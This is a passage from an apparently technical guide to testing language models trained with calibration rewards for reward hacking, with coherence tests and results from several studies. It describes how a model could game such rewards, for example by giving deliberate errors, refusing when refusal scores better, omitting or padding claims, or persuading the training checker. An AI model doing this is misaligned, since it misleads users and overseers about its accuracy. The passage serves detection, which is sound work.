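| 3. Accuracy against share answered | Confidences that don't rank answers | The curve is flat, or has a few large steps |
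| 4. Number, duplication and specificity of claims | Omission, padding and vagueness | Accuracy rises while claims become fewer, more repetitive or broader |
| 5. A checker not used in training | Exploiting the training checker | Only the training checker accepts more answers than before |
| 6. Unfamiliar subjects | Confidence copied from the training data | Accuracy falls but confidence doesn't |
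| 7. Coherence | Confidences that can't all be probabilities | Confidences in related claims contradict each other |

The first test is for deliberate errors because they can make the calibration figures look perfect, as happened when Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone.

**Accuracy by difficulty.** The tester sorts the questions by how often the twin answers them correctly, then draws new answers from the twin for the comparison. Reusing the same answers would make the twin look too good on "easy" questions and too bad on "hard" ones, because luck partly determined the sorting. Sorting by the trained model's own mistakes would also mislead, because even honest confidences look too high on a set of wrong answers. With 500 questions in a band and an accuracy near 20%, chance alone can separate two equally good models by about 5 percentage points. Tan and colleagues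 found much larger drops in accuracy on hard questions under hackable rewards. The tester also reads the wrong answers given at very low confidence, because a model that has stopped attempting answers often repeats a filler such as "Unknown".

**Forced answers.** The prompt now requires a best answer and a confidence for every question. If the model that skipped the harder half also states 95% on those questions, its Brier score rises from 0.048 to 0.205, which is worse than the honest model's 0.144. If it states 60% instead, its score is also 0.144, so its confidences were sound and its only failure was skipping questions.

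Some models will still refuse to answer. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test with four-choice questions, scores a refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would inflate the scores of models that refuse the hardest questions. But a refusal then gets an average Brier score of 0.1875, which is better (lower) than the 0.24 for an honest answer with a 0.6 chance of being right. Refusing improves the average Brier score whenever that chance is between 0.25 and 0.75. Scoring by correctness minus the Brier score removes this advantage, because the refusal then averages 0.06 and the honest answer 0.36.

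**Accuracy against share answered.** The tester ranks the forced answers by confidence and calculates the accuracy of the top 10%, 20% and so on. In the example, the honest model's accuracy is 95% when it answers up to half the questions, 83% when it answers three quarters and 77.5% when it answers all of them. The constant reporter's accuracy is 77.5% throughout. Answers with the same confidence have no natural order, so Meyer and colleagues average over all possible orders. On 99 trivia questions, they measured the area under the curve of error rate against share answered (lower is better). For DeepSeek Flash, the area was 0.009 when answers were ranked by stated confidence and 0.046 when they were ranked by agreement among samples, which could take only four values.

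For open-ended prompts, the tester should use the same external program to split texts from the starting model and the trained model into claims. The tester then counts the distinct claims, measures how specific they are and checks how many facts from a reference list each text contains. A rise in accuracy from 80% to 90% is no improvement if the number of correct, distinct claims has fallen from 16 to 9. These counts don't detect a shift from useful facts to obscure ones, so someone who doesn't know which model wrote which text should also read a sample of pairs.

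An independent checker, such as one with different sources or a person with time to look things up, can relabel a sample of the model's answers. If the model learned to persuade the training checker, the share of answers that the training checker accepts and the independent one rejects will have grown during training. The sample must include accepted answers as well as rejected ones. Meyer and colleagues inspected every trivia answer that their program marked wrong, which raised the measured accuracy of DeepSeek Flash from 86% to 90.9% and that of Claude Sonnet 5 from 88% to 91.9%. In one case, the reference answer was that Jimmy Connors had won ten Grand Slam tennis titles, but the model had correctly said eight. Without the correction, a confident right answer would have counted as overconfidence. But the researchers didn't inspect the answers marked right, so their audit could only raise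 the measured accuracy.

**Unfamiliar subjects.** RLCR was almost perfectly calibrated on HotpotQA but had an ECE of 0.21 on other tasks. The tester should report each subject separately, since overconfidence in one can cancel underconfidence in another when their answers are binned together. If the AUROC stays about the same and only the calibration error grows, a few hundred labelled answers from the new subject are enough to rescale the confidences. If the AUROC falls towards 0.5, the model's confidences don't separate right answers from wrong ones in that subject, and the system should send those questions to a person or look up the answers.

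### Coherence tests

Some faults show up without any labels. Suppose the tester asks a model, in separate sessions, how likely it is that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 (70%), in 1859 (40%), in the 1860s (60%) and not in 1869 (45%). These answers break three rules of probability:

- Confidences in mutually exclusive answers can't sum to more than 1, but 1869 and 1859 get 1.10.
- A broader claim can't be less likely than a narrower one, but the decade gets less than the year.
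- A claim and its denial must sum to 1, but here they get 1.15.

Incoherent confidences also earn less reward under a proper score than coherent ones could. If a model gives 70% to the claim that the canal opened in 1869 and 45% to its denial, lowering both by 7.5 points reduces their combined Brier penalty by 0.011, whether or not the claim is true. Training may still not correct the incoherence if it never includes questions about denials.

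In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) applied such tests to the commercial decision model Jev and the open model Qwen3.8-27B. They used 160 items, each with three labels, exactly one of which applies. Most items asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The rest asked what conclusion a set of medical passages supports. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied, whether it didn't, and whether one of the other two did. They also posed each item as a multiple-choice question. Qwen's results in the table are based on the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word.

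| Test | Coherent value | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim plus denial, average distance from 1 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| Sum over the three labels | 1 | 1.14 | 0.71 |
| Narrower claim rated over 0.05 above a broader one | 0% | 8.4% | 14.5% |
| Yes/no against multiple choice, average difference | 0 | 0.091 | 0.131 |

Repeating identical questions showed that random variation could account for only about 0.013 of Jev's 0.064. Jev gave the three labels an average probability of 0.38, so their probabilities added up to 1.14 instead of 1. Its multiple-choice probabilities always added up to 1, so testing only in that format would have missed the excess.

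Qwen rejected both the claim and its denial in 196 of 480 pairs. When it wrote out its probabilities, the average distance between the sum of the two probabilities and 1 fell to 0.122, and the more common error was to accept both. A tester should therefore collect confidences in the form that users will see. The study compares only two models and can't show what made Jev more coherent. Some of the incoherence may also come from sensitivity to wording. When Meyer and colleagues used equivalent prompts to ask for confidence in the same trivia answers, the confidences changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold.

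Passing these tests proves little by itself. Li and colleagues note that a model could satisfy all their rules by giving every label a probability of one third and every denial two thirds, which conveys nothing about the item. Matta and colleagues found that models that state nearly 100% confidence in everything seem to follow the rule about broader and narrower claims, because there is hardly any room to break it. When they measured confidence by agreement among sampled answers, the model was less confident on the logically easier question 31% of the time, compared with 4.9% for its stated confidences. In *JevBench* (2026), 84% of the tests of one rule about combined claims were cases where the rule could not have been broken. A tester should count only the cases where a failure was possible.

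Models with similar accuracy can also differ widely in coherence. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the incoherence of 15 models' stock-return forecasts by the profit that someone betting against them could guarantee. That profit varied about a hundredfold across the models, while their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, but making a model's forecasts coherent doesn't necessarily improve them. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, adjusted a model's forecasts until they passed certain consistency checks. The adjusted forecasts did no better on other checks and were no more accurate.

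### Failures that would pass

A separate checker helps only if its errors are independent. If two checkers each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, 1% of false claims get past both. If both rely on the same mistaken encyclopedia article, as many as 10% could. Two language models trained on similar text may share many misconceptions, and asking one model repeatedly is an even weaker check. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, DeepSeek Flash repeated its original error in all three additional samples for four of its nine wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for two of its eight. A model that learned such an error from the training labels would look accurate, calibrated and coherent, and the twin would have learned it too. Only evidence from outside the shared source, such as an original document or a measurement, would reveal the error.

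Tests can also miss rare failures. If 500 test prompts produce no deliberate errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. A fault that appears only in long conversations, or only when a prompt mentions high stakes, won't appear unless the test includes those conditions. Questions about past events can't show whether a forecaster would try to influence future events.

Using any of these tests repeatedly weakens it, as does comparing many checkpoints. A developer who adjusts the reward and retrains until the model passes should therefore set aside separate questions, coherence checks and human labels, and use them only once, on the final model.
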